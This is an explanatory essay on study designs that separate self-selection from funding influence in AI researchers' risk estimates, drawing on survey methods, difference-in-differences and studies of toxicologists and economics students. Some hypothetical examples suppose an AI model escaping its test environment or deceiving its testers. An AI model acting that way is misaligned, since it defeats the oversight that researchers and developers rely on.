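The evidence that grantees exaggerate is much weaker than the evidence that OpenAI restricted criticism. No leaked grant agreement seems to show a safety funder forbidding reassuring statements, and no group of former grantees seems to have admitted inflating their estimates. But grantees can tailor their language without any agreement, so exaggeration may leave no document that could leak.

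The high estimates from the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 aren't conclusive either, because the leaders knew their answers would be public. Some may have given a higher number to impress colleagues and funders, and others may have given a lower one to avoid looking extreme.

A better test would compare researchers' grant applications with their own answers to an anonymous survey. If their estimates of AI risk were higher in the applications, they would probably be exaggerating for funders. Comparing the applications that one team sends to a safety funder and to a government agency would also show whether the team tailors what it says to the funder, although a change of emphasis need not be dishonest.

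### Anonymous and signed answers

An anonymous survey is the simplest way to find out what researchers actually think. Its main weakness is that they may not believe the promise of anonymity. If a survey records employer, speciality and seniority, a manager could recognise the only senior interpretability researcher at a small lab. An outside organisation could collect the answers and publish only broad categories, but respondents would still have to trust it. Anonymity also makes it harder to follow people over time, unless each person uses a private code that links their answers.

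Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones could show how much people adjust what they say. Suppose researchers recruit 200 lab employees and randomly assign half to answer anonymously and half under their own names for publication. If 45% of the anonymous group and 30% of the named group put the risk at 10% or more, publicity seems to have lowered the share by 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 2 to 28 points.

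The main weakness of this method is that worried employees may refuse to answer once they learn that their names will appear. The researchers would then mistake refusals for changed answers. Opposite pressures can also cancel out. If ten employees hide their worry and ten others exaggerate it to match their chief executive, the overall result will stay the same even though twenty people are misreporting their views.

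### Paying for accurate forecasts

Rewarding accurate forecasts gives people a reason to say what they believe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI model will escape from its test environment within a year. Under the scoring rule from the debating competitions, an honest answer gives her a 79% chance of winning the prize. If she says 5% to protect her employer, her chance falls to about 73%. With a prize of $1,000, the lie costs her about $60 on average. That is very little to someone with millions of dollars in shares, so the forecasts should also be anonymous.

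This method fails for extinction because people can collect a reward only if humanity survives, and in that case the scoring rule gives the highest reward to those who said the risk was zero. A researcher who believes the risk is 30% would therefore earn the most by saying 0%. Waiting a century to settle the question would also make the reward worthless to most people.

Rewarding accurate forecasts of nearer events would encourage people to be honest about those events, but they could still misreport their extinction estimates without penalty.

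### List experiments

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without anyone knowing who holds it. For example, researchers could randomly divide lab employees into two groups. The first would see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked for more than one AI company" and "I read research papers most weekends". The second would see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer should stop training more powerful models". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with.

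Suppose employees in the first group agree with 2.1 statements on average, and those in the second group, whose list also includes the sensitive statement, agree with 2.4. Because employees were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The difference of 0.3 therefore means that about 30% of employees hold the sensitive view. If only 20% agree with it when asked directly, about 10% of employees, on balance, are hiding the view.

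The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. It doesn't protect someone who agrees with all five statements, because her answer reveals that she holds the sensitive view. It can estimate how many people put the risk above some threshold, but not the exact probability each person gives.

The biggest practical problem is noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment typically has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct survey of 2,000. With 400 lab employees and typical harmless statements, the estimate of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 48%. Giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement on only one, would roughly halve the variance, but comparing lab staff with safety grantees would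 still be very difficult. Even with 2,000 people, a standard list experiment reliably detects only differences between groups of more than 20 percentage points.

The gain in honesty from a list experiment may not be worth the loss of precision. Blair and colleagues reviewed thirty years of these experiments and found that misreporting usually shifted results by less than 10 points. They found almost no misreporting on questions about prejudice, but people did overstate their support for authoritarian governments. AI employees don't risk prison for their answers, as people under such governments might, but they may have a great deal of money at stake. For the few thousand people who work on frontier AI, an anonymous direct question from a trusted outsider would probably be more useful than a list experiment.

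### Speaking freely can look like changing one's mind

People who leave a job may start saying what they already believed. Suppose an employee thinks the risk is 30% but says 10% while she works at a lab, then says 30% after leaving. Her colleague believes the risk is 10% while he works there and raises his estimate to 30% when he leaves. A study that interviewed both of them before and after they left would record the same 20-point rise for each, although only the colleague changed his mind.

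The problem is that

change in stated view = change in held view + change in distortion

where distortion is the difference between what someone says and what she believes. It can also hide a real change. If an employee believes 30% but says 20%, and after leaving becomes less worried and honestly says 20%, she will appear not to have changed at all. A move to a safety nonprofit adds another complication, because she may stop understating the risk for her employer and start overstating it for her funder. Well-known departures such as those of Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023, are therefore hard to interpret from public statements alone.

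Surveying researchers anonymously before and after they leave a job would help show whether their beliefs changed or only their public statements. If their anonymous answers stay the same while their public ones change, they are probably speaking more freely. Asking them only afterwards what they used to believe is less reliable, because people may remember their old views as closer to their current ones than they were. The timing of a change also helps distinguish the two, because a researcher can start speaking freely on the day she leaves, but new colleagues would probably need longer to change her mind.

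In May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from agreements not to criticise the company. Many people became free to speak at about the same time, without changing jobs, and they learned nothing new about AI from the release. Researchers could therefore study the agreement's effect by comparing these people's public comments before and after the release with those of former employees who had never signed. If criticism rose suddenly only among those who had signed, that would suggest the agreement had been keeping them quiet. The test would be imperfect, because Vox's revelations could have made those who had signed angrier at OpenAI, and some may still have feared that the company would stop them from selling their shares.

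## Why one survey cannot separate the explanations, and what repeated measurement adds

Suppose that researchers at safety organisations put the chance of extinction at 25% on average, and researchers at frontier labs put it at 5%. Part of this 20-point gap may exist because the jobs changed people's answers. The rest would have existed anyway, because the people who took jobs at safety organisations already had different views from those who took jobs at labs.

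Economists have a notation for this kind of problem, which Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) set out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*. Let *D* be 1 for someone who works at a safety organisation and 0 for someone who works at a lab. Let *Y*(1) be the estimate a person would state if she worked at a safety organisation, and *Y*(0) the estimate the same person would state if she worked at a lab. Then

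E[*Y*(1) | *D* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 0] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *D* = 1] + (E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 0])

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". The left side is the gap a survey finds. On the right, the first term is the effect of the safety job on those who took it, and the bracket is the difference that would have existed even without the job.

If the safety staff would have averaged 17% working at labs, their jobs account for 8 points of the gap (25 − 17) and selection accounts for the other 12 (17 − 5). But nobody can observe the 17%, because these people don't work at labs.

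The formula gives the effect only for people who took the safety job, and the effect on others might be different. Someone who has worried about AI for ten years might say much the same wherever she works, while a lab engineer who has never thought about it might express very different views after joining a safety organisation. *Y* is a stated view, so the effect includes changes in what people are willing to say as well as in what they believe.

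### Two fields with the same gap

Two hypothetical fields each have 100 people in safety organisations and 100 in labs. In the first, the sorted field, people chose employers that matched the views they already held. In the second, the persuaded field, everyone started with a 15% estimate of AI risk and took whatever job was available. The safety jobs then raised people's estimates by ten points, and the lab jobs lowered them by ten.

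| | Average before taking the job | Average two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted field, safety staff | 25% | 25% |
| Sorted field, lab staff | 5% | 5% |
| Persuaded field, safety staff | 15% | 25% |
| Persuaded field, lab staff | 15% | 5% |

A survey taken after two years would get the same answers in both fields. Surveying ten times as many people would measure the gap more precisely but would not show what caused it. A repeated cross-section, with a fresh sample each time, would find an overall average of 15% in both fields in both years. Answers would be more spread out at the start in the sorted field, but this difference would be hard to interpret in practice, because people take jobs at different times and the spread also changes as people enter and leave the field.

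A single survey could compare new recruits with long-serving staff. In the persuaded field, a recruit to a safety organisation would say 15% and a veteran 25%. But the same gap would appear if less worried recruits tended to leave early, or if the organisation used to attract only very alarmed people and now hires more widely.

Surveying the same people twice distinguishes the two fields, because nobody's answer changes in the sorted field, while everyone's changes by ten points in the persuaded field.

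A Harvard event in March 2026 is a small example of how linked answers can show change in the same people's views. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took questions from an audience of about 180. Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated, reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They could link the before and after answers of 89 people, whose average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

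When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the average was 16.2%. A survey of the Harvard audience taken only after the talk would have found an average about 41 points higher, and readers might have credited the talk. The linked answers show that about 34 of those points existed before Soares spoke. The comparison is rough, because the Harvard question assumed that AI companies would face little outside interference, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023. Still, most of the gap came from who chose to attend.

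(The audience's median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but this is misleading. People chose between seven ranges, and the person in the middle moved up by one. Of the 89, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.)

### Movers compared with stayers

The Harvard event lasted about an hour, so outside news can't explain much of the change. A study of careers takes months or years, during which AI can change a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 when asked the same question again nine months later. The question was about impact rather than danger, but the result shows that expert opinion can shift quickly without anyone changing jobs.

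The usual remedy is to compare *movers*, who change employer or funder during the study, with *stayers*, who don't. If news makes everyone more worried, the stayers' answers show by how much. The estimated effect of the move is

(movers' average after − movers' average before) − (stayers' average after − stayers' average before)

Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose a study follows university researchers for a year in which several AI systems cause frightening accidents and some of the researchers take jobs at safety organisations.

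| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Stayers | 7% | 12% | +5 points |
| Difference | 5 points | 8 points | +3 points |

The movers' estimates rose by 8 points, but the stayers' rose by 5 without a new job, so the move accounts for only 3. Influence therefore explains 3 points of the final 8-point gap, and selection explains the other 5.

This calculation assumes that movers and stayers would have changed by the same amount if nobody had moved, which economists call parallel trends, and that the move had no effect before it happened. Neither assumption requires the groups to start out alike. Roth and colleagues point out that the method allows for selection as long as the bias it causes is the same before and after the move.

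So the comparison still works if worried people choose safety jobs, but not if people who are *becoming* more worried do. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) works out how much an analyst has to know about people's reasons for moving. Under its "no free lunch" result, an analyst who assumes nothing about those reasons can trust the comparison only if everyone's views would have changed by exactly the same amount without the move. That is very unlikely for AI researchers, who don't all react to a new model in the same way. A study of their views therefore has to find out why people moved.

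The result can also depend on whether change is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose the year's accidents double the odds that every researcher assigns to extinction, and the new jobs have no effect. Movers who started at 12% would rise to about 21%, and stayers who started at 7% would rise to about 13%. The movers would have risen by about 3 percentage points more than the stayers, which looks like an effect of the job, even though the odds doubled in both groups. When movers and stayers start far apart, a study should check whether its result holds on both scales.

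### Changing one's mind first

Suppose a group of researchers estimates AI risk at 8%, 12% and 16% in three yearly surveys, then joins safety organisations and answers 20% in the fourth. Researchers who stay in their jobs answer 8% every year. The last two surveys alone would suggest that the new jobs raised the movers' estimates by four points. The earlier surveys show a pre-trend, in which the movers' estimates were already rising by four points a year before they changed jobs, so this looks like self-selection.

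A study therefore needs at least two surveys before the move, and preferably more. Even then, failing to find a pre-trend doesn't prove there was none. Roth and colleagues warn that tests for pre-trends often have little power, which is likely to be a problem with a few dozen movers. They describe a more cautious approach, which assumes that any hidden difference in trends after the move is no bigger than the largest one seen before it. If movers' yearly changes differed from stayers' by at most 2 points before the move, and by 6 in the year of the move, the effect would be between 4 and 8 points.

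Pre-trends can also be temporary. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed that people's earnings tend to fall shortly before they enter a job-training programme. Many other programmes show the same pattern, now known as Ashenfelter's dip (Smith, *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*). People often sign up because they have had a bad year, and many would have recovered without training. A before-and-after comparison then counts the recovery as a benefit of the programme (Zhang, 2026, *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*).

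Assumptions about the dip can change even the sign of the result. In *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings* (1984), Ashenfelter and Card studied men who entered a large American training programme in 1976. The trainees earned $200 less in 1975 than in 1970, after adjusting for inflation, while a comparison group's earnings rose by about $1,700. To allow for the dip, they had to assume which year's earnings had led people to enrol. When they assumed it was 1976, the programme seemed to raise yearly earnings by $9 or $439, depending on the years compared. When they assumed it was 1975, it seemed to lower them by $736 or $873.

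Among AI researchers, the equivalent might be a temporary spike of worry. Imagine a researcher who normally puts the risk at 10%. She reads about a model that escaped from its test environment, raises her estimate to 20% and applies for a job at a safety organisation. She would have returned to 10% without the new job, but with it she settles at 15%. A study that surveyed her just before and just after the move would record a fall of five points, even though the job left her estimate five points higher than it would otherwise have been.

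More frequent surveys would help reveal such spikes, but a study that tracks only people's risk estimates could still miss why they changed jobs. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, used experimental data to estimate what trainees would have earned without training. They found that changes in labour-force status drove participation more than changes in earnings did, so adjusting for earnings alone wasn't enough. Similarly, an AI researcher might change jobs because her contract ended or she fell out with her manager. A panel should ask about job circumstances as well as risk.

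A researcher's views can also change between accepting a job and starting it. She may read her new employer's papers, talk to future colleagues, or look for reasons to feel good about her decision. Suppose she puts the risk from AI at 10% when she accepts an offer in March, 13% in August, and 18% a year after starting in September. A study that used August as its "before" survey would find an effect of 5 points when the true effect was 8. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) derives the general rule that the comparison gives the true effect minus any change the decision caused before the first survey.

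A rise before the move could therefore be a reason for moving or a result of having decided to move. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) makes the general point that a pre-trend can reflect either or both. Here, the first is self-selection and the second is influence. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask movers when they first thought of leaving, when they applied and when they accepted. A rise that began before someone considered leaving points to self-selection, while one that began after they accepted the offer points to influence.

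### Unusual answers tend to fade

People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This distorts the comparison between movers and stayers when people change jobs because of how worried they feel at the time. Ghanem and colleagues show that, in a simple version of this case, the bias equals the initial gap between movers and stayers multiplied by the share of it that would have faded anyway. If movers start 10 points above stayers and a fifth of that gap would have faded, the movers would have fallen 2 points relative to the stayers without changing jobs. A safety job that raised their estimates by 5 points would therefore appear to raise them by only 3.

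The reverse happens at labs. People who join when they are calmer than usual about AI risk will tend to become a little more worried afterwards, which partly hides any calming effect the lab has. So when people join employers who share their views, regression to the mean makes funding influence look smaller than it is, while a pre-trend towards the new employer's view makes it look bigger.

Matching each mover with a stayer who gave the same estimate before the move can increase bias. Suppose that people bound for safety organisations usually say about 20%, people who stay at universities usually say about 6%, and a study matches members of the two groups who happened to say 13%. If half of each group's departure from its usual view was chance, the movers' average will rise to 16.5% by the next survey and the stayers' will fall to 9.5%. The study will show a seven-point effect even if the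 new jobs had no influence. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference-in-differences studies* notes that matching on earlier results reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

Matching on several years of answers is safer, because one odd answer matters less. Zhang's method also matches on the most recent answer, to capture a person's current mood as well as their usual view. But the method needs many earlier surveys of each person.

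### People who stop answering

Some people in any panel stop replying, possibly for reasons related to their views. Suppose 100 researchers join labs with an average risk estimate of 20%. A year later, half have lowered their estimates to 10% and half are still at 20%, so the true average change is −5 points. If half of those who stayed worried have quit and no longer reply, the remaining responses come from 50 people at 10% and 25 at 20%. The measured change is then −6.7 points, which overstates how much the labs reduced people's worry.

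At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who answered before the talk have no linked answer from after it. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. They may have found the talk unconvincing, or they may have had to leave for an unrelated reason.

Researchers running a careers study should keep contacting people after they leave their new job, and should count them as movers even if they quit within weeks. They can also check whether people who dropped out of the study gave different answers at the start from those who stayed in it. However, this won't show whether the dropouts' views changed after they stopped replying.

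### One event behind both the move and the change

Sometimes the same event makes a researcher change her mind and leave her job. A lab might discover that a new model can deceive its testers, and several alarmed employees might leave for nonprofits. Around the time they moved, they would become much more worried than university researchers who knew nothing about the discovery. A comparison of the two groups would wrongly attribute that difference to the nonprofits, when it came from the discovery at the lab.

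It would be fairer to compare the people who left with colleagues who saw the same evidence and stayed. This removes the part of the change that the whole team shared, but those who left may have reacted more strongly to the evidence than those who stayed. Surveying the whole team soon after the discovery, before anyone leaves, would show whether they reacted more strongly.

Similar problems arise when a study tries to measure how colleagues influence one another. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then both gain weight. Someone who knew about the friendship but not the injuries might conclude that one had influenced the other.

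### Friends who already think alike

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin with the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because his friend Joey inspired him. Ian and Joey might instead have become friends because both love thrills, which also makes both likely to jump. Or they might both be on a bridge that is collapsing. If an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, Shalizi and Thomas conclude, "there is just no way to separate selection from influence observationally."

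This problem remains even when a study questions the same people repeatedly. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with a hidden trait. People with similar values of the trait tended to become friends, and those with higher values changed faster over time, but no one influenced anyone else. A standard analysis, which used friends' earlier behaviour to predict a person's later behaviour, estimated a negative effect in 4,010 of 5,000 runs, as if people were reacting against their friends. With no influence, only about half of the estimates should have been negative.

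Repeated measurement didn't help because the hidden trait affected how fast people changed as well as where they started. AI researchers could have a trait like this, such as being easily moved by abstract arguments. Two researchers who share it might meet at a reading group, become friends, take jobs in the same office and both raise their estimates of AI risk whenever a more capable model appears. It would look as though one was persuading the other.

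Shalizi and Thomas mention a partial remedy, which is to find people who are similar to a person's friends but can't have influenced her. In a safety organisation, these could be recruits who have accepted offers but haven't started. If the answers of Ines's current officemates predict her next answer much better than the recruits' answers do, the difference probably comes from working together. This assumes that the recruits are as similar to Ines as her officemates are, and that she hasn't talked to them.

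Shalizi and Thomas also ran a simulation in which everyone began with a random choice and then copied their neighbours. People of the same social type were more likely to be connected, but type had no effect on what anyone chose. After a while, type still predicted choice, and the association could reverse within a single run. Two AI labs could likewise come to hold different views because staff copy their colleagues, without management or money favouring either view. A before-and-after study would correctly find that joining one of these labs changed people's minds, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the salary caused the change.

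### Changes that researchers did not choose

Many of these problems arise because people choose when and where to move. Some changes of job or funding are outside their control, which makes those changes more like an experiment.

Grant competitions are a good example because an application that just misses the funding line is usually much like one that just clears it. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with 623 who narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on all eleven characteristics examined, such as earlier publications and the standing of their institutions. A narrow win brought an average of $1.3 million over five years.

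A safety funder could do the same with views. It would ask all applicants for their estimates of extinction risk before the funding decision and again a year later, preferably through an outside organisation that promised not to show the funder individual answers. Funded and rejected applicants would all have wanted safety funding, so self-selection into applying couldn't explain a difference between the two groups.

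The design assumes that the funder awards grants mainly in order of score. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* explains that the design has problems when funders pass over well-scored proposals for lower-ranked ones that suit their priorities. If staff at a safety funder did this for borderline applicants whose outlook they shared, it could reintroduce selection by funders.

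Exceptions unrelated to applicants' views are easier to handle. If 80% of applicants just above the line get money and 20% of those just below it do, crossing the line raises the chance of a grant by 60 percentage points. If applicants just above the line then give estimates 3 points higher on average, the effect of a grant on applicants whose funding depended on which side of the line they fell is 3/0.6, or 5 points. This works only if crossing the line changes views through the grant alone, and not, say, through the encouragement of a good score.

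Drop-out remains a problem. Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss gave scientists a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system over the next ten years. Those who remained later published a higher share of highly cited papers than the narrow winners. To check whether this was only because weaker scientists had left, Wang and colleagues removed low-performing winners until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, and the near misses were still ahead. A study of views that found higher risk estimates among grant winners could likewise remove the most worried winners and check whether the difference remained.

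A comparison at the cut-off also measures a grant's effect only on borderline applicants. The effect might be small for someone who had already planned a career in AI safety and larger for someone who applied on a whim.

The collapse of a funder provides a different test because it takes money away from strong and weak grantees alike. If grants had been keeping estimates of AI risk high, estimates should fall among grantees who lost their funding, compared with similar grantees of a funder that survived. This assumes that the collapse affects views only by removing the money. But a scandal could also make grantees doubt the ideas they associated with the funder, and those who hurriedly apply elsewhere could have new reasons to sound worried.

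Layoffs are most useful for separating self-selection from funding influence when a company closes a whole team for financial reasons. If managers choose whom to dismiss, they may keep people whose views they like. Even when a whole team closes, researchers choose where to go next, so only their departure is involuntary.

*Job-to-Job Transitions, Sorting, and Wage Growth* (Jinkins and Morin, 2017) offers some evidence on how much that choice matters, using records for 1.6 million Danish workers from 2000 to 2010. If a worker's pay depended only on the worker and the firm, moving from a low-paying firm to a high-paying one should raise pay by as much as the opposite move lowers it. Among people who moved directly between jobs, the gains were larger than the losses, which suggests they were choosing jobs that suited them. Workers hired from unemployment showed no such imbalance, presumably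 because they accepted almost any offer. Laid-off AI researchers may therefore sort themselves less than other movers do, though people with scarce skills can often still be choosy.

Comparing moves in both directions is useful for views too. Suppose that, after subtracting the change among stayers, people who move from universities to labs fall by 3 points and people who move from labs to universities rise by 7. Let *e* be the amount by which a lab lowers people's estimates, and *d* a drift that affects all movers, perhaps because changing jobs makes people rethink their work. Then

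−*e* + *d* = −3 and *e* + *d* = 7

so *e* is 5 and *d* is 2. A study of moves into labs alone would have put the calming effect at 3 points.

This calculation assumes that a lab's effect on people's views disappears when they leave. If the effect lasts, because they learned something or acquired a habit of thought, joining and leaving won't produce mirror-image changes in view even though the influence is real. Self-selection can also produce mirror-image changes without any influence, if people who are growing calmer join labs and people who are growing alarmed leave them. To rule this out, researchers need to know how people's views were changing before they moved.

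### How many researchers a study needs

The main practical obstacle is finding enough movers. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives the usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

*n* = 2*σ*²(1.960 + 0.842)² / *Δ*²

*σ* is the standard deviation of individual changes, which measures how much they vary from person to person, and *Δ* is the difference the study is designed to detect. The value 1.960 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

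If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a difference of 5 points requires an *n* of 2 × 225 × 7.85 / 25, or about 141 movers and 141 stayers. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many, about 565 in each group.

Stayers are much easier to find than movers, so a study can recruit more stayers to reduce the number of movers it needs. With five stayers for every mover, it would need about 85 movers and 424 stayers. If 5% of researchers changed sector in a year and half of those invited answered both surveys, the study would still have to invite about 3,400 people to get 85 movers.

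The formula treats each person's change as independent, but movers who join the same employer may change together. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard correction, which is to multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*

where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and *ICC* is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. If 20 movers join each employer and 5% of the variation is between employers, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1.95, from 141 to about 275 in each group. This could be a serious obstacle for studies of frontier labs, because there are so few of them.

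A study large enough to detect an effect may still measure it imprecisely. With 141 people in each group, an observed difference of 5 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. Smaller studies are more likely to miss real effects. Naqvi and colleagues point out that when an underpowered study does find a significant effect, its estimate of the size is probably too large. A large effect found among 20 people who left one lab would therefore deserve particular caution.

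### What each mechanism predicts

With several surveys before and after each move, the timing of any change in views can help identify its cause. The table compares movers' views with those of stayers, so it leaves out changes that affect everyone. More than one row can apply to the same person.

| Mechanism | Before the move | At the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection on long-held views | Movers already differ, and the gap is steady | No change | The gap stays the same |
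| Self-selection after a change of mind | Movers' views shift before they apply | No sudden change | The shift may continue, level off or fade |
| Selection by funders | Successful applicants already differ from rejected ones | No change | The gap between them stays the same |
| Influence of pay, role or colleagues on held views | No shift until the person accepts the offer | Little immediate change | Views move gradually, and may partly return after the person leaves |
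| Influence on stated views only | Public answers may differ from anonymous ones | Public answers change suddenly, anonymous ones don't | The change lasts as long as the pressure does |
| Learning from new information | No shift | Views change once the person sees the evidence | The change outlasts the job, and outsiders follow when the evidence becomes public |

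## What studies of other professions found

People have suspected that training or funding shapes the views of toxicologists, economics students, politicians and doctors. Self-selection seems to explain most of this apparent influence among economics students and politicians, but payments from drug companies do change what doctors prescribe. Toxicologists' and nuclear scientists' judgments of risk vary with their employer, but the surveys that found this didn't follow anyone over time, so the cause is unclear.

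### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

Toxicologists are a close parallel to AI researchers because they also have to judge dangers they can't test directly. They give a chemical to rats and mice and infer what it would do to people. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 American toxicologists about such inferences. (Neil published the full study in 1992 as Nancy Kraus.) One question was whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that it causes cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, put the same question to 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993, and then to 312 British ones in 1994 for *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996). These are the shares who agreed:

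| | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry toxicologists were the least willing to agree in all three countries. The Canadian gap could be due to chance, since the groups there had only 37 to 60 people, and so could the British gap. But chance is unlikely to explain why all three surveys found a gap in the same direction, including one of 27 points.

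The British answers also contain a hint of motivated reasoning. When Slovic and colleagues asked whether animals' reactions to chemicals reliably predict human reactions, 52% of industry toxicologists said yes, compared with 37% of academics. Industry toxicologists therefore trusted animal tests more than academics did in general, but less when a test found cancer. However, government toxicologists, who did not sell chemicals, showed much the same pattern. The share who trusted the tests fell from 50% to 35% when the tests found cancer. Both groups had more experience of assessing risks than academics did, and they may have learned to distrust results in which cancer appears only at very high doses.

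Other answers point towards selection. British academics were also more likely than industry toxicologists to rate suntanning and alcohol as moderate or high risks, by over 15 percentage points in each case. A chemical company has little reason to want its staff relaxed about suntanning, so the two groups probably differ in their general attitude to danger. Part of the gap may be due to sex, since women rated most hazards as riskier than men did and made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry toxicologists. But even if women had been 30 points more likely than men to rate a hazard as a moderate or high risk, the different share of women would explain less than 5 points of the gap.

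Neil and colleagues call the difference between employers an "affiliation bias", which goes further than a single survey can justify. The reports on Canada and Britain more cautiously conclude that finding the cause would take research designed for that purpose.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) found a similar pattern in views on nuclear risk when they surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers for *Politics and scientific expertise*. Those in universities and in state or local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. Life scientists also saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the differences between employers remained after controlling for field.

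The split within government suggests that profit isn't the only interest that matters. The federal government was responsible for disposing of the country's most dangerous nuclear waste, while a state might have to host it. Scientists at each level of government tended to hold the view that suited their employer. But a scientist who thought nuclear waste was easy to manage might have been more willing to join a federal nuclear programme, and the survey can't show whether the view or the job came first.

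### Economics students and their donations

Critics of economics have long worried that it makes students selfish, because its textbook models usually assume that people pursue only their own interests. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) tested this with donation records from the University of Zurich. Each semester, students could tick boxes to give 7 francs to a fund for needy students, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, or both. The records covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters.

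Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students. Students made their first decision before their first lecture, and at that point 68.0% of new economics students gave, compared with 72.8% of other new students. About two-thirds of the overall gap therefore existed before any teaching began.

A comparison of students at different stages would have been misleading:

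| Stage | Economics students who gave | Other students who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (about two years) | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Main | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Doctoral | 61.3% | 60.6% |

The gap grows from 4 points to 14 between the first two stages, which is what we would expect if two years of economics made people less generous. But it disappears among doctoral students, who have studied the most economics. The rows are also hard to compare because only students who pass exams reach the main stage.

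Students also specialise at the main stage, in either economics proper or business. At that stage, 66% of the economics students gave, compared with 54% of the business students. Frey and Meier found that before specialising, 73% of the future economics group and 61% of the future business group had given. The gap was 12 points both before and after the split, so it came from which students chose business. Giving fell by about 7 points in both groups, which could be a sign of influence, but the earlier and later figures cover partly different people.

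To remove this problem, Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions with the same student's earlier ones. This test could use only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once, and it showed no significant effect of studying economics.

The test does less to rule out influence than Frey and Meier's conclusion suggests. Their estimate for one extra semester of economics, added up over eight semesters, would lower a student's chance of giving from 68% to about 64%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 74%, so the true effect could be zero, or larger than the original gap. A second version of the test, based on stages of study instead of semesters, pointed slightly towards economics making people more generous. The records are strong evidence that selection came first, but much weaker evidence that influence was absent.

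### What economics courses may change

*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a smaller study that measured opinions as well as behaviour. Girardi and three colleagues surveyed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the beginning and end of a semester. Some were taking intermediate microeconomics, the course that relies most heavily on models of self-interest, and the others were taking nutrition.

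Surveys of selfishness can mislead, because a course might make students more willing to admit selfish motives without changing how they behave (Conversable Economist, *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish*, 2024). Girardi's team partly avoided this problem by having the students play games for real money.

The economics students began the semester with a much more favourable opinion of markets than the nutrition students, and were slightly less generous and slightly further to the right. Over the semester, the two groups' views and behaviour changed by about the same amount, so Girardi attributes the initial differences to selection. The possible exception was immigration, where economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive policy.

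The first survey may have come too late to separate selection from influence. Students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one, and any influence from that earlier course would look like selection. The study in Massachusetts could also have missed modest effects. Even if the 207 students were evenly split between the courses, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in how much the two groups changed.

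Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021), in *Economics students*, suggest a reason why studies of this subject disagree. They think that selection determines students' preferences, while teaching changes their beliefs about other people. In 2010 they surveyed about 600 students at the University of Granada in Spain. One statement measured compassion, by asking whether respondents worried more about others having less money than about how much they had themselves. Another was that fewer people will be willing to work if unemployment benefits rise. These are the shares who scored at least 4 out of 7 for agreement:

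| | Economics and business | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion, first year | 39% | 51% |
| Compassion, later years | 43% | 56% |
| Benefits discourage work, first year | 78% | 74% |
| Benefits discourage work, later years | 87% | 65% |

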